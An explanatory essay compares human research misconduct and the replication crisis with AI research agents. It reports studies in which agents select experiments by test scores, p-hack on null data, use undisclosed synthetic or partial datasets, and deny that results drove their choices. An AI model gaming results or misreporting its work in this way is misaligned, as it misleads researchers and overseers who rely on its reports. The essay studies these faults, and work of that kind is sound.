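# Human research misconduct and the replication crisis as a guide to gaming by AI research agents

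## What went wrong in human science, and why compare AI research agents with it?

During the 2010s, scientists came to recognise that many published findings in psychology, medicine and other fields do not reappear when researchers test them again with new data. This problem is called the replication crisis. A test with new data is a replication, while a reproduction only reruns the original analysis on the original data. Researchers in metascience, the study of how research is done, have since recorded which habits produce unreliable findings and how common those habits are, and have tried out remedies.

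AI research agents now raise similar worries. These are AI systems that carry out several steps of research themselves, such as proposing hypotheses, running code, analysing data and writing up the results. They can repeat scientists' statistical mistakes much faster. But they have no careers to lose, and their operators can log everything they do. Whether a lesson from human science applies to them depends on what caused the problem in people.

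### The vocabulary

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets nine heads. A fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 2 per cent of the time. That figure is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. By convention, many fields call a result "statistically significant", or positive, when p is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists, as when a fair coin gives nine heads and the experimenter reports that it is loaded. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that does exist, so a trial with power 0.8 misses a working drug one time in five.

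Suppose a researcher's drug shows no benefit in her patients as a whole. She tests men, women and the over-sixties separately, finds a benefit in the over-sixties with p = 0.04, and reports only that result. This is p-hacking, which means trying several analyses or stopping points and reporting those that reach significance. If she then writes her introduction as though she had predicted a benefit for older patients, she is also hypothesising after the results are known, or "HARKing". Publication bias means that positive results are more likely to be published than null ones. For example, ten laboratories might test the drug, and only the one that finds a benefit by chance submits a paper. Fabrication means reporting made-up data or results, such as blood-pressure readings for patients nobody examined.

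The numbers are false only in the last case. The other cases are questionable research practices, choices short of fabrication that make a result look stronger than the evidence warrants.

### How honest tests produce false findings

If a researcher runs m independent tests at the 5 per cent significance level when there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^m. That is 23 per cent for 5 tests, 64 per cent for 20 and 99.4 per cent for 100. Tests on the same data overlap, which usually makes the chance lower, but it still rises with each additional test. A researcher who runs 20 tests in good faith and reports the best one is as likely to report a false positive as one who does the same to deceive.

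It matters just as much how many of the hypotheses were true to begin with. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, set out the calculation for a whole field of research. In terms of the prior, meaning the share of tested hypotheses that are true, it reads:

share of positive findings that are true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior))

Ioannidis uses R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses, so a prior of 0.1 corresponds to R = 1/9. If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with that prior, power of 0.8 and the usual significance threshold of 0.05, they will detect 80 of the 100 true ones, and 45 of the 900 false ones will come out significant by chance. So 80 of the 125 positive findings are true, or 64 per cent. The false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false, is 36 per cent, even though nobody has done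 anything wrong.

Ioannidis then added bias and competition to the calculation. Bias, u, is the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers present as positive. Competition means that several teams test the same hypothesis, and one positive result among them is enough for a claim. Applying the formulas to the same 1,000 hypotheses gives these figures.

| Conditions (prior 0.1, threshold 0.05) | True positives | False positives | Share true |
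|---|---|---|---|
| Power 0.8, no bias | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Power 0.2, no bias | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| Power 0.8, bias u = 0.2 | 84 | 216 | 28% |
| Power 0.8, ten independent teams, no bias | 100 | 361 | 22% |

The ten-team row doesn't require misconduct either, only that people notice the one success and ignore the nine failures. The prior can also be far lower than 0.1. In Ioannidis's example, a study screens 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and perhaps ten of them are truly linked to it. With power 0.6, a variant that just crosses the threshold has about 12 chances in 10,000 of being a true link. In the same essay, he warned about fields that are still experimenting with their analytical methods and report only their "best" results, and he gave artificial intelligence as an example of such methods.

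This arithmetic alone does not establish the claim in the essay's title, because the result depends on the values one puts in. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they called the proof partly circular, because the model weakens the evidential value of studies so much that hardly any design could produce a credible finding. Ioannidis (2007) replied under the same title that the credibility of his examples ranged from 0.1 to 85 per cent depending on the design, and that most small or non-randomised research would fall below 50 per cent even without bias. The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, although real effects vary in size. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (Neves, Tan and Amaral, 2022) dropped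 that assumption in a simulation and still found high proportions of false positives whenever selective publication, bias, low power and unlikely hypotheses were combined. Whether most published findings are false is therefore open to dispute, but the explanation of how these conditions produce false findings looks solid.

### A few flexible choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used a simulation in *False-Positive Psychology* to estimate how large the bias is likely to be in practice. They drew random numbers for two groups of 20 imaginary participants, so that any "effect" had to be false, and then analysed each sample as a flexible researcher might. They did this 15,000 times for each kind of flexibility.

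When there is no real effect, an honest single test should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time. Measuring two related outcomes and being free to report either one or their average raises the rate to 9.5 per cent. Adding ten participants per group if the first test fails, then testing again, gives 7.7 per cent. Choosing whether to control for gender gives 11.7 per cent, and running three experimental conditions but reporting whichever comparison works gives 12.6 per cent. A researcher who does all four gets a false positive 60.7 per cent of the time. If that rate replaces the 5 per cent in the worked example above, only about 15 per cent of positive findings are true, even on the generous assumption that the studies detect every real effect.

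Testing for significance while still collecting data raises the false-positive rate more than many researchers suppose. In another of the simulations, the researcher starts with 10 observations per group, tests after each additional one, and stops on reaching significance or 50 observations per group. The false-positive rate is 22 per cent.

Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment on 20 students to illustrate the point. It "showed" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than listening to an instrumental piece did (p = 0.040). Selective choices produced this impossible result, even though the participants were real, the statistical methods were legitimate, and every statement in the write-up was true.

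Simmons and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about which analysis is right and researchers' desire for a significant result, and explicitly not to malice. They reviewed about 30 articles in one journal to see how psychologists discard implausibly fast or slow reaction times, and found cut-offs for "too slow" ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Each cut-off is defensible, and a researcher who wants a particular answer will tend to be most convinced by the one that produces it, and may never notice that they made a choice.

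### How common is it?

Official records are of little help in estimating how common research fraud is, because few cases are confirmed. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) cites two counts of fraud confirmed by the US government, one of about one scientist in 100,000 and the other of about one in 10,000. Fanelli also pooled seven surveys in which scientists reported on themselves, and estimated that 1.97 per cent had fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once (95 per cent confidence interval 0.86 to 4.45). Up to 33.7 per cent admitted other questionable practices. In surveys about colleagues, 14.12 per cent of respondents knew of someone who had falsified data.

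Both the 2 per cent and the 14 per cent are uncertain. The 2 per cent is probably too low, because scientists have good reason to hide their own misconduct, while the 14 per cent may be too high, because several people may report the same colleague. The wording of the questions also matters. The self-reported rate falls to 1.06 per cent when only questions that use the words "fabrication" or "falsification" are counted, which suggests that some people who alter data do not think of it as falsifying. In one group of biomedical trainees that Fanelli cites, 4.9 per cent said they had modified results, but 81 per cent said they would pick, drop or invent data if a grant or a publication depended on it.

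A more recent and much larger survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022), collected answers from 6,813 academics in the Netherlands about the previous three years. Its questions on fabrication and falsification used randomised response, in which chance (a coin toss, say) decides whether a person answers the question or gives a prescribed reply. No single "yes" is then an admission, but the overall rate can still be calculated. The estimates were 4.3 per cent for fabrication and 4.2 per cent for falsification. About half the respondents (51.3 per cent) said that they frequently engaged in at least one of eleven questionable practices. The most common was failing to submit valid negative studies for publication (17.5 per cent), which means that publication bias begins before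 any editor sees the paper. Randomised response is better than a plain questionnaire, so the higher misconduct figures deserve some weight. But only 21 per cent took part at the institutions where the response rate could be calculated, and nobody knows how honest those who did not respond are.

Headline figures for questionable practices need more careful interpretation. The best-known survey, published in 2012, found that 94 per cent of the American psychologists who responded admitted to at least one, which many people took as proof that such conduct is normal. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) object in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* that doing something once is different from doing it regularly. Nine in ten of their 4,709 respondents in five countries had used at least one questionable practice in recent publications, but the rates that took account of frequency were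 on average about three times lower. The figures also depend on which practices a survey lists. In *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity*, a 2026 survey of researchers in Portugal, about 91 per cent reported at least one of twelve practices, but among the most common were crediting authors who had contributed too little and citing papers without consulting them, faults that do not turn a null result into a positive one.

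### From 2011 to the SCORE results

Surveys record only what scientists admit, so researchers also repeat published studies to find out how much of the literature is sound. In the years after the paper by Simmons and colleagues, while psychology was also dealing with the fraud of the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel, large collaborations repeated studies in psychology, then in laboratory economics and preclinical cancer biology. Across the earlier projects in the social and behavioural sciences, roughly half of the well-powered replication attempts succeeded, with effects about half the original size.

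The largest recent effort was SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reported its replication study in April 2026. The study tested positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. The teams used the original materials where they could and preregistered each replication, filing a time-stamped plan of hypotheses and analyses before seeing results. The replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 of 274 claims, or 55.1 per cent. Some papers supplied several claims, and counting each paper once gives 80.8 of 164 papers, or 49.3 per cent. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

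The "about half" figure is uncertain because researchers do not agree on what counts as a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success to the papers they studied, and the rates ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, so it was not an independent test.

Other parts of the programme looked at the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. The teams then tried to reproduce 143 papers, and got precisely the published result for 54 per cent of them and at least approximately the published result for 74 per cent. In a separate study of 100 papers, independent analysts often got different estimates from the same data.

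A replication rate alone cannot show whether findings failed because researchers skewed their analyses or because of bad luck. In the honest field from the worked example, 80 of 125 positive findings are true. If other laboratories repeat all 125 with power 0.8, they will confirm about 64 of the true findings and, by luck, one or two of the false ones. That is a success rate of a little over half, close to what SCORE found, in a field with no misconduct. The match doesn't show that the real social sciences are honest, and surveys give ample reason to think that researchers there do skew their analyses.

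A replication can fall short of the original for other innocent reasons. Tyner and colleagues selected only positive results to replicate, and chance is more likely to have inflated the estimate in a study that had to cross a threshold to qualify. The replications were not selected this way. In a sample of 200 papers, they found that 89.6 per cent of all reported outcomes were significant, so much of the selection had happened before they chose their studies. A replication can also miss a real effect, contain its own errors, or differ from the original in some way that nobody thought important.

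Replication remains very useful for deciding what to believe. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that it raises the probability that a finding is true. In their worked example, a positive finding has a 64 per cent chance of being true, which rises to about 97 per cent if it also passes an unbiased replication. Replication cannot remove a flaw that both studies share, such as a faulty measure. This limitation would matter more if the second study came from another copy of the same AI system.

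### When a lesson carries over to agents

The closest counterpart in AI to these faults is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For instance, an agent asked to raise a program's score on a test might copy the test's answers into the program. P-hacking similarly satisfies the measure "p below 0.05" without supplying the evidence it was supposed to stand for. This resemblance alone doesn't show that findings about human scientists apply to agents, since two systems can show the same symptom for different reasons. A finding carries over if its cause is also present for agents, and the causes that matter here are selection on results, motive, and lack of scrutiny.

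Selection on results is the easiest case for the comparison. The multiple-testing formula applies to anything that runs tests and reports the best of them. The selection can happen anywhere in the pipeline, meaning the model, prompts, tools and selection rules that together produce the agent's research output. A person who runs an honest agent ten times on ten fresh samples and keeps the most striking report is in the same position as Ioannidis's ten teams. Speed and low cost make this worse because they increase the number of tests.

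The comparison is harder to make for motive. In the Dutch survey, each one-standard-deviation increase in perceived publication pressure was associated with 1.22 times the odds of frequent questionable practice. For fabrication and falsification the estimate was 1.09, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.59, so it is unclear from the survey whether pressure matters there. An agent doesn't want tenure or fear disgrace. But if its training rewarded high scores or impressive-looking results, it may have something that works like ambition, and the lesson about career pressure would then apply to reward. This would have to be tested for each agent.

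Gopalakrishna and colleagues found that when researchers rated detection by reviewers one step more likely, their odds of fabrication or falsification were 0.62 times as high. This is a correlation among volunteers, and honest people may simply have more faith in reviewers. Still, lack of scrutiny might be the easiest cause of misconduct to remove for agents. Human scientists leave patchy records, as the 24 per cent figure for available data illustrates, whereas an agent's operators can keep a trace log, a record of its actions, code, intermediate results and stated reasons. The log provides scrutiny only if it is complete and someone checks it.

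A single practice can also have several causes, not all of which apply to agents. Unreported null results, for example, stem partly from researchers' ambitions and partly from simple selection among results, which can still occur in an agent with no ambitions. Even where a cause is clearly present in agents, it is only a reason to expect the same fault. Experiments on agents are needed to establish that the fault occurs and how often.

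## Which human research faults have been observed in AI research agents?

In controlled tests, AI research agents have done something close to p-hacking, and have reported results from data they generated themselves without saying so. Other tests checked whether agents peek at the answers or report only the more flattering measure, and found no clear evidence of either. Many of these results come from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which tested two open-source agents that do machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

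Machine learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train a model on the first, compare versions of it on the second (the validation set), and measure its final performance on the third (the test set), which should play no part in any earlier choice. If they try several methods on the test set and report only the best score, that score is too high, for the same reason that the smallest of 20 p-values is too low.

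Luo and colleagues invented a task for their tests. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". On an existing task, a model might score well by remembering answers from its training data, a problem called contamination. Inventing a task reduced this risk and let the experimenters control the difficulty and work out the best score an honest method could reach.

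### Choosing the winner after seeing the score

Both systems run several experiments and then use an automatic scoring step to pick the most promising one. Luo and colleagues tested whether test-set scores affect that pick. They took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects per system, chosen so that the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and left everything else unchanged. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

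| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

If the scoring step ignored test results, the two columns for each system would be about the same. The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate almost half the time when that candidate's test score looked best. The reversed candidates are rather artificial, since a careful scientist would also hesitate over an experiment that did well in validation and badly on the test. But the scoring step should not have had access to the test results. The experiment does not show how much this selection inflates the scores in finished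 papers.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) provides newer evidence on p-hacking in its original, statistical sense. The study gave four coding agents (general-purpose systems that write and run code) simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent, and the highest rate among the four was 98 per cent. An honest single test would produce a significant result 5 per cent of the time, and the four flexible choices that Simmons and colleagues simulated raised that rate to 60.7 per cent.

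The instructions encourage a search, so a human assistant who followed them would probably find something too. Some of the agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but Gunsilius and colleagues show that this does not solve the problem, because the agent has already looked at the data when it decides which tests to count.

The researchers also tested whether results drove the agents' choice of analysis. They reran each agent on subsamples of a real dataset and compared how often it chose its original analysis overall with how often it did so when that analysis looked favourable. On data from a well-known minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its original analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis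 2.42 times as often when it was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. Some agents strongly favoured analyses with favourable results while claiming not to, so an agent's denial is weak evidence that it chose its analysis independently of the results.

Agents do not always p-hack, however. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues gave coding agents political-science datasets with known null results. By default, the agents' estimates stayed close to the published ones. The agents refused when asked outright to manipulate the analysis, although some requests got past the refusals. Because the studies were already public, the agents may have recalled the standard analysis. Luo and colleagues designed their task to avoid this contamination problem.

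These two studies can be reconciled because an agent can recognise a request to manipulate data as misconduct, while a request for a compelling finding sounds like ordinary research. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, similarly got opposite conclusions from one health dataset by giving two agents opposite goals and restricting both to defensible methods.

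### Made-up data without peeking

To test whether the systems look at the test answers, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in the test set. Even a method that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then score only about 80 or 70 per cent, so a score well above that would suggest that the system had used the test answers. They ran each system 20 times.

Neither system peeked, but The AI Scientist v2 scored 100 per cent in three runs and 97.48 per cent in a fourth because it had used only part of the supplied data or generated a new dataset. It did the same in another run that barely passed the ceiling. Agent Laboratory used a subset of the data in one run, which lifted its score to 71 per cent against a ceiling of 70, and synthetic data in another, which brought no suspicious gain. Neither of its two papers disclosed the change, and nor did some of The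 AI Scientist v2's papers. Luo and colleagues found the substitutions by examining code and logs. An automated auditor also needed the code and logs to perform much better than chance.

Later news reports are consistent with the preprint, though they appear to contradict it. Shah presented the work at the World Conferences on Research Integrity on 6 May 2026. According to Library Learning Space (2026), he reported that both systems had made up data and p-hacked, meaning that they ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. The made-up data corresponds to the undisclosed synthetic datasets, and the p-hacking to the selection on test scores. The preprint's reassuring findings concern two other faults, peeking at test data and deliberately misusing metrics.

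NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports Shah as saying that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. Luo and colleagues' account of the runs doesn't support that motive. In Agent Laboratory's run, the logged reason for using synthetic data was faster training or prototyping. This also isn't quite fabrication as human investigators usually meet it, because the system did run the experiment and obtain the number. But readers of the paper are still misled into thinking that the number came from the supplied benchmark.

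### Easy benchmarks and convenient metrics

A benchmark is a standard dataset on which researchers compare methods, and a researcher who wants a method to look good can choose an easy benchmark. Luo and colleagues built 20 versions of the symbol task, from very easy to very hard, and gave them random names. They listed the versions in a new order each time, each with a previous best score, which was higher for the easier versions. Each system had to choose four.

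Agent Laboratory picked the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4 per cent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and removing the previous scores hardly changed this (79.6 per cent). This is a careless way to choose benchmarks, but it favours neither easy nor hard ones when the list is shuffled. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy benchmarks when it could see the previous scores. It then made 47.1 per cent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0 per cent when it could not see the scores. Only about a third of its 1,000 proposals named a benchmark. Choosing benchmarks with high previous scores lets a paper report an impressive accuracy, but it differs from the human habit of picking a weak competitor, because a high previous score does not make a benchmark easier to beat.

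To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, one that gave more weight to items with many shapes and one that gave more weight to items with many colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system that reported only the higher one would be choosing its outcome measure as a p-hacker does.

When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering number. When they listed the colour measure first, Agent Laboratory reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape measure, which was the more flattering number, in the other three. Three cases are too few to tell selective reporting from chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs, and in 16 it reported neither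 and used a different measure. Luo and colleagues concluded that the choices were arbitrary and not deliberate misuse. With ten runs in each condition, their test could have missed a mild preference for flattering numbers.

### Null results and stories told afterwards

Human scientists often leave null results unpublished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw agents make nearly the opposite mistake. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and web access. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

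The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors, then ruled them out using small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They presented negative results from underpowered experiments as substantive findings, although such results provide almost no evidence. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats but kept the same design. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent, so agents do not always run more experiments when experiments are cheap.

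Repeating one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. But the study covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. It measured research quality, so a rejection for poor judgement is not evidence for or against fabrication or p-hacking.

The people who run the agents can still introduce publication bias. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

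The evidence for HARKing is thinner. Kucharski's *The era of the statisticAIn?* describes an informal demonstration in which Claude analysed a dataset of pure noise and gave a plausible explanation for each spurious finding. HARKing would also require the agent to present these explanations as predictions made beforehand.

### Imitation, training or the pipeline

These faults have at least three possible explanations. Language models learn from human writing, including a research literature full of positive results, so an agent may imitate what published papers look like. Developers then train the models by rewarding outputs that people or automatic tests rate highly, which could teach an agent to aim for impressive results. Or the faults may come from a selection step that someone built into the pipeline.

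The evidence is strongest for the selection step. Luo and colleagues reversed only the test scores, so the scores must have caused the change in the systems' choices. Both systems use a language model for this step, so imitation or training may explain why the model favours high test scores. A developer can remove this source of bias by withholding the scores until the choice is final, even without knowing which explanation is right.

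The AI Scientist v2 favored easy benchmarks in its proposals, before it had run any experiments, so selection among finished experiments cannot explain that preference. Imitation or training could. Either could also explain the behavior of the coding agents in the study by Gunsilius and colleagues, where the request itself gave the agents a reason to search. The refusals that Asher and colleagues saw seem more likely to come from training, since scientific papers contain few examples of an analyst declining to p-hack. If so, training can discourage a fault as well as encourage it.

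To tell whether a fault comes from imitation or from reward, researchers would need to run the same model before and after reward-based training, with identical prompts and tools. Outsiders can rarely do this with commercial models, because developers usually release only the finished version.

The percentages from Luo and colleagues are a poor guide to how often current agents commit these faults, because the models they tested are old. They mostly kept the two systems' default models, and where one was no longer available they used o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Kirgis and colleagues studied Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were in use in mid-2026. Only Gunsilius and colleagues tested models as recent as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, and their results show that selection on results persists in better models.

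## How do bad methods spread when nobody intends to cheat?

A scientist or an agent can select on results within one project by keeping the most flattering of several analyses. Selection can also act on a whole field, because the laboratories that publish most tend to train the people who start new laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argued that this field-wide selection spreads poor methods even if every scientist is honest and trying to find the truth.

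Their argument needs only Darwin's three conditions for natural selection: research methods differ between laboratories, some methods help a laboratory survive, and new laboratories inherit their methods from old ones. A student who trains in a laboratory that runs many quick studies will probably run her own the same way, and she is more likely to get one if hiring committees count papers. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2013 averaged 22 publications, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005.

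### A field of 100 laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath tested the logic in a simulation of 100 laboratories. Each has a power, W, which is the chance that it gets a positive result when its hypothesis is true. This covers the laboratory's whole procedure and not just its statistical test. Each also has an effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid false positives. Together they determine its false-positive rate, α:

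α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

If W is 1, α is also 1 whatever the effort, because the only way never to miss a true hypothesis is to say yes to all of them. Below that, more effort means fewer false positives. But careful work takes time, so at each step of the simulation the chance that a laboratory starts a new study is

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

One hypothesis in ten is true. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each paper earns the laboratory a point.

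A laboratory with power 0.8 and effort 75 has a false-positive rate of 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.05, so it resembles the honest field from the earlier example. The table compares it with two less careful laboratories of the same power.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies per 100 steps | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62.5 | 7.8 | 36% |
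| 15 | 20% | 76.5 | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. Working faster accounts for only a small part of the difference, and the rest comes from false positives.

After each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most points founds a new laboratory, which copies its parent's methods with occasional small random changes. Laboratories do not learn which methods earn the most points, and they never change their own methods.

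When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power evolve, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so every study produced a positive result. They considered this unrealistic because institutions can check some aspects of power, so they fixed power at 0.8 and let effort evolve from a starting value of 75. Effort fell, and the share of false discoveries rose.

### Replication delays the decline

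Replication did not stop this in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even though careless laboratories had more to lose from being checked. A laboratory lost 100 points, the value of 100 papers, each time another laboratory failed to replicate one of its findings. Even when half of all studies had to be replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly.

To find out why, they ran a simpler simulation without evolution, in which half the laboratories had effort 75 and half had effort 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories scored higher on average, but the highest scores went to a few careless ones that, by luck, avoided a failed replication. With evolution, the next generation descends mainly from the top scorers, so it inherits their careless methods.

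The paper also modelled laboratories whose replication rates could evolve, but those results were wrong. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kohrt rebuilt the model from its written description and got a different curve. A coding error in the original had kept every laboratory at its initial replication rate. In the corrected version, laboratories turn to replication until nearly all their studies are replications, because the model's journals accept a replication whatever its result, so laboratories can publish with little effort. Once effort has fallen far enough, new false positives become more rewarding and replication declines again. The false-positive rate reaches 0.67, as in the bottom row of the table. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction and kept their conclusion, which the new results support.

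The simulation shows the direction of change but not its likely speed. It replaces one laboratory in 100 at each step and runs for a million steps, so the whole field turns over 10,000 times. If a laboratory lasted 30 years, that would take 300,000 years. Real scientists also copy successful colleagues on purpose, which Smaldino and McElreath expect to speed up the change. Still, inheritance without deliberate copying, at the simulated pace, cannot explain much of what happened to psychology within one lifetime.

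### Fifty years of low power

For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath assembled 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The psychologist Jacob Cohen had warned in 1962 that most studies in his field were too small to detect the effects they were looking for, and others repeated the warning for decades. Yet power showed no upward trend. Average power to detect a small effect, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times in four.

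This fits the theory, since small studies cost little and a laboratory can run many of them. It also fits an explanation that relies less on selection, in which scientists know that small studies are poor but run them anyway to advance their careers. Smaldino and McElreath think both explanations are probably partly right, but say the evidence is not enough to settle the question. The reviews also end in 2011, just as psychology's reforms were beginning.

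Another difficulty is that selection in the model pushes power up, while the data show it staying low. The data don't test the model directly, because "power" means something different in each. A laboratory that tests 20 people and then tries a dozen analyses has low statistical power, but it will get a positive result most of the time, which is high power in the model's sense. A model by Higginson and Munafò is closer to the data. According to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, laboratories in that model do best for themselves by chasing novel findings with small studies of 10 to 40 per cent power.

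### Conditions under which careful work wins

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort brings a laboratory no advantage except fewer failed replications. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, gave it another. They assumed that a laboratory can also use effort to choose better hypotheses, by developing theory and reading earlier work. The share of its hypotheses that are true is then

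(b₀ + b₁ × (e − 1)) / e

where b₀ is the share with no effort and b₁ the most that effort can achieve. With their values of 0.01 and 0.25, a laboratory with effort 1 picks a true hypothesis 1 per cent of the time, and one with effort 10 does so 22.6 per cent of the time.

This small change creates a second stable outcome, in which effort stays high and false positives are rare. A careful laboratory that cuts its effort slightly now picks worse hypotheses but is still careful enough to reject most of them, so it publishes less. Giving every laboratory the better hypotheses regardless of effort does not help. Effort then collapses as before, because it no longer improves a laboratory's hypotheses. Replication alone does not produce good science in this model, though it can be enough in a field that has some theory. The low-effort outcome also remains stable, so a field that has reached it won't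 recover by itself.

Funders might also change the outcome. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) added grants to the original model and compared ways of awarding them. Funding laboratories by past publications led to runaway false discoveries, and a pure lottery only delayed them. Giving each grant to the most rigorous applicant kept false discoveries low, at least when grants were small enough that laboratories had to keep winning them. A lottery that excluded only laboratories with false-positive rates above 30 per cent often cut the false discovery rate by 60 per cent compared with a pure lottery or funding by publications.

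Without funding for rigour, publishing negative results improved methods only when those results counted almost as much as positive ones. Better peer review had to be nearly perfect to do the same. Otherwise, it improved the published literature while laboratories kept using bad methods.

The funding result depends on the generous assumption that the funder knows how often each laboratory produces false positives. Smaldino and colleagues admit that rigour is hard to judge and that applicants would game any automatic measure of it. They also dropped the rule that careful work is slower, which probably makes their remedies look better than they are.

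### From laboratories to agents

The three conditions plausibly hold for research agents too. Pipelines differ in their prompts, scaffolds (the code that controls a model's tools, memory and search) and model checkpoints (saved versions of the trained model). People copy prompts and code that seem to work, and developers build each checkpoint on an earlier one. But selection happens through two separate processes. Developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts, and users choose among finished pipelines.

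| | Laboratories | Reinforcement learning | Users choosing pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Power, effort, replication rate | Many attempts by one model | Prompts, scaffolds, checkpoints |
| What the next generation inherits | Habits, through students and imitation | Changes to the model's weights | Copied prompts and code, and the underlying model |
| What brings success | Publications | Score from a test, a person or another model | Benchmark scores, reviewer scores, user approval, low cost |
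| Length of a generation | A career | One update of the weights | Until users switch |
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody in particular | The developer | Nobody in particular |

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that the underlying model largely determined how a research agent performed and behaved, while the scaffold contributed little. If this is right, pipelines that look different may share the same habits because they use the same few models, and switching scaffolds will not change those habits much.

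Reinforcement learning differs from the simulated field in that no agents compete or die out. A single model changes in response to its scores, much as a scientist learns from experience what journals accept. If the score depends on getting a significant finding, the developer is training the model to p-hack, perhaps without realising it. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research tasks, warns that reward may reinforce shortcuts instead of better research, but does not measure this effect. The closest measurements come from tasks other than research. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which optimising models for human approval made them sycophantic at the expense of accuracy, and another in which fine-tuning agents to win over an audience increased harmful behaviour.

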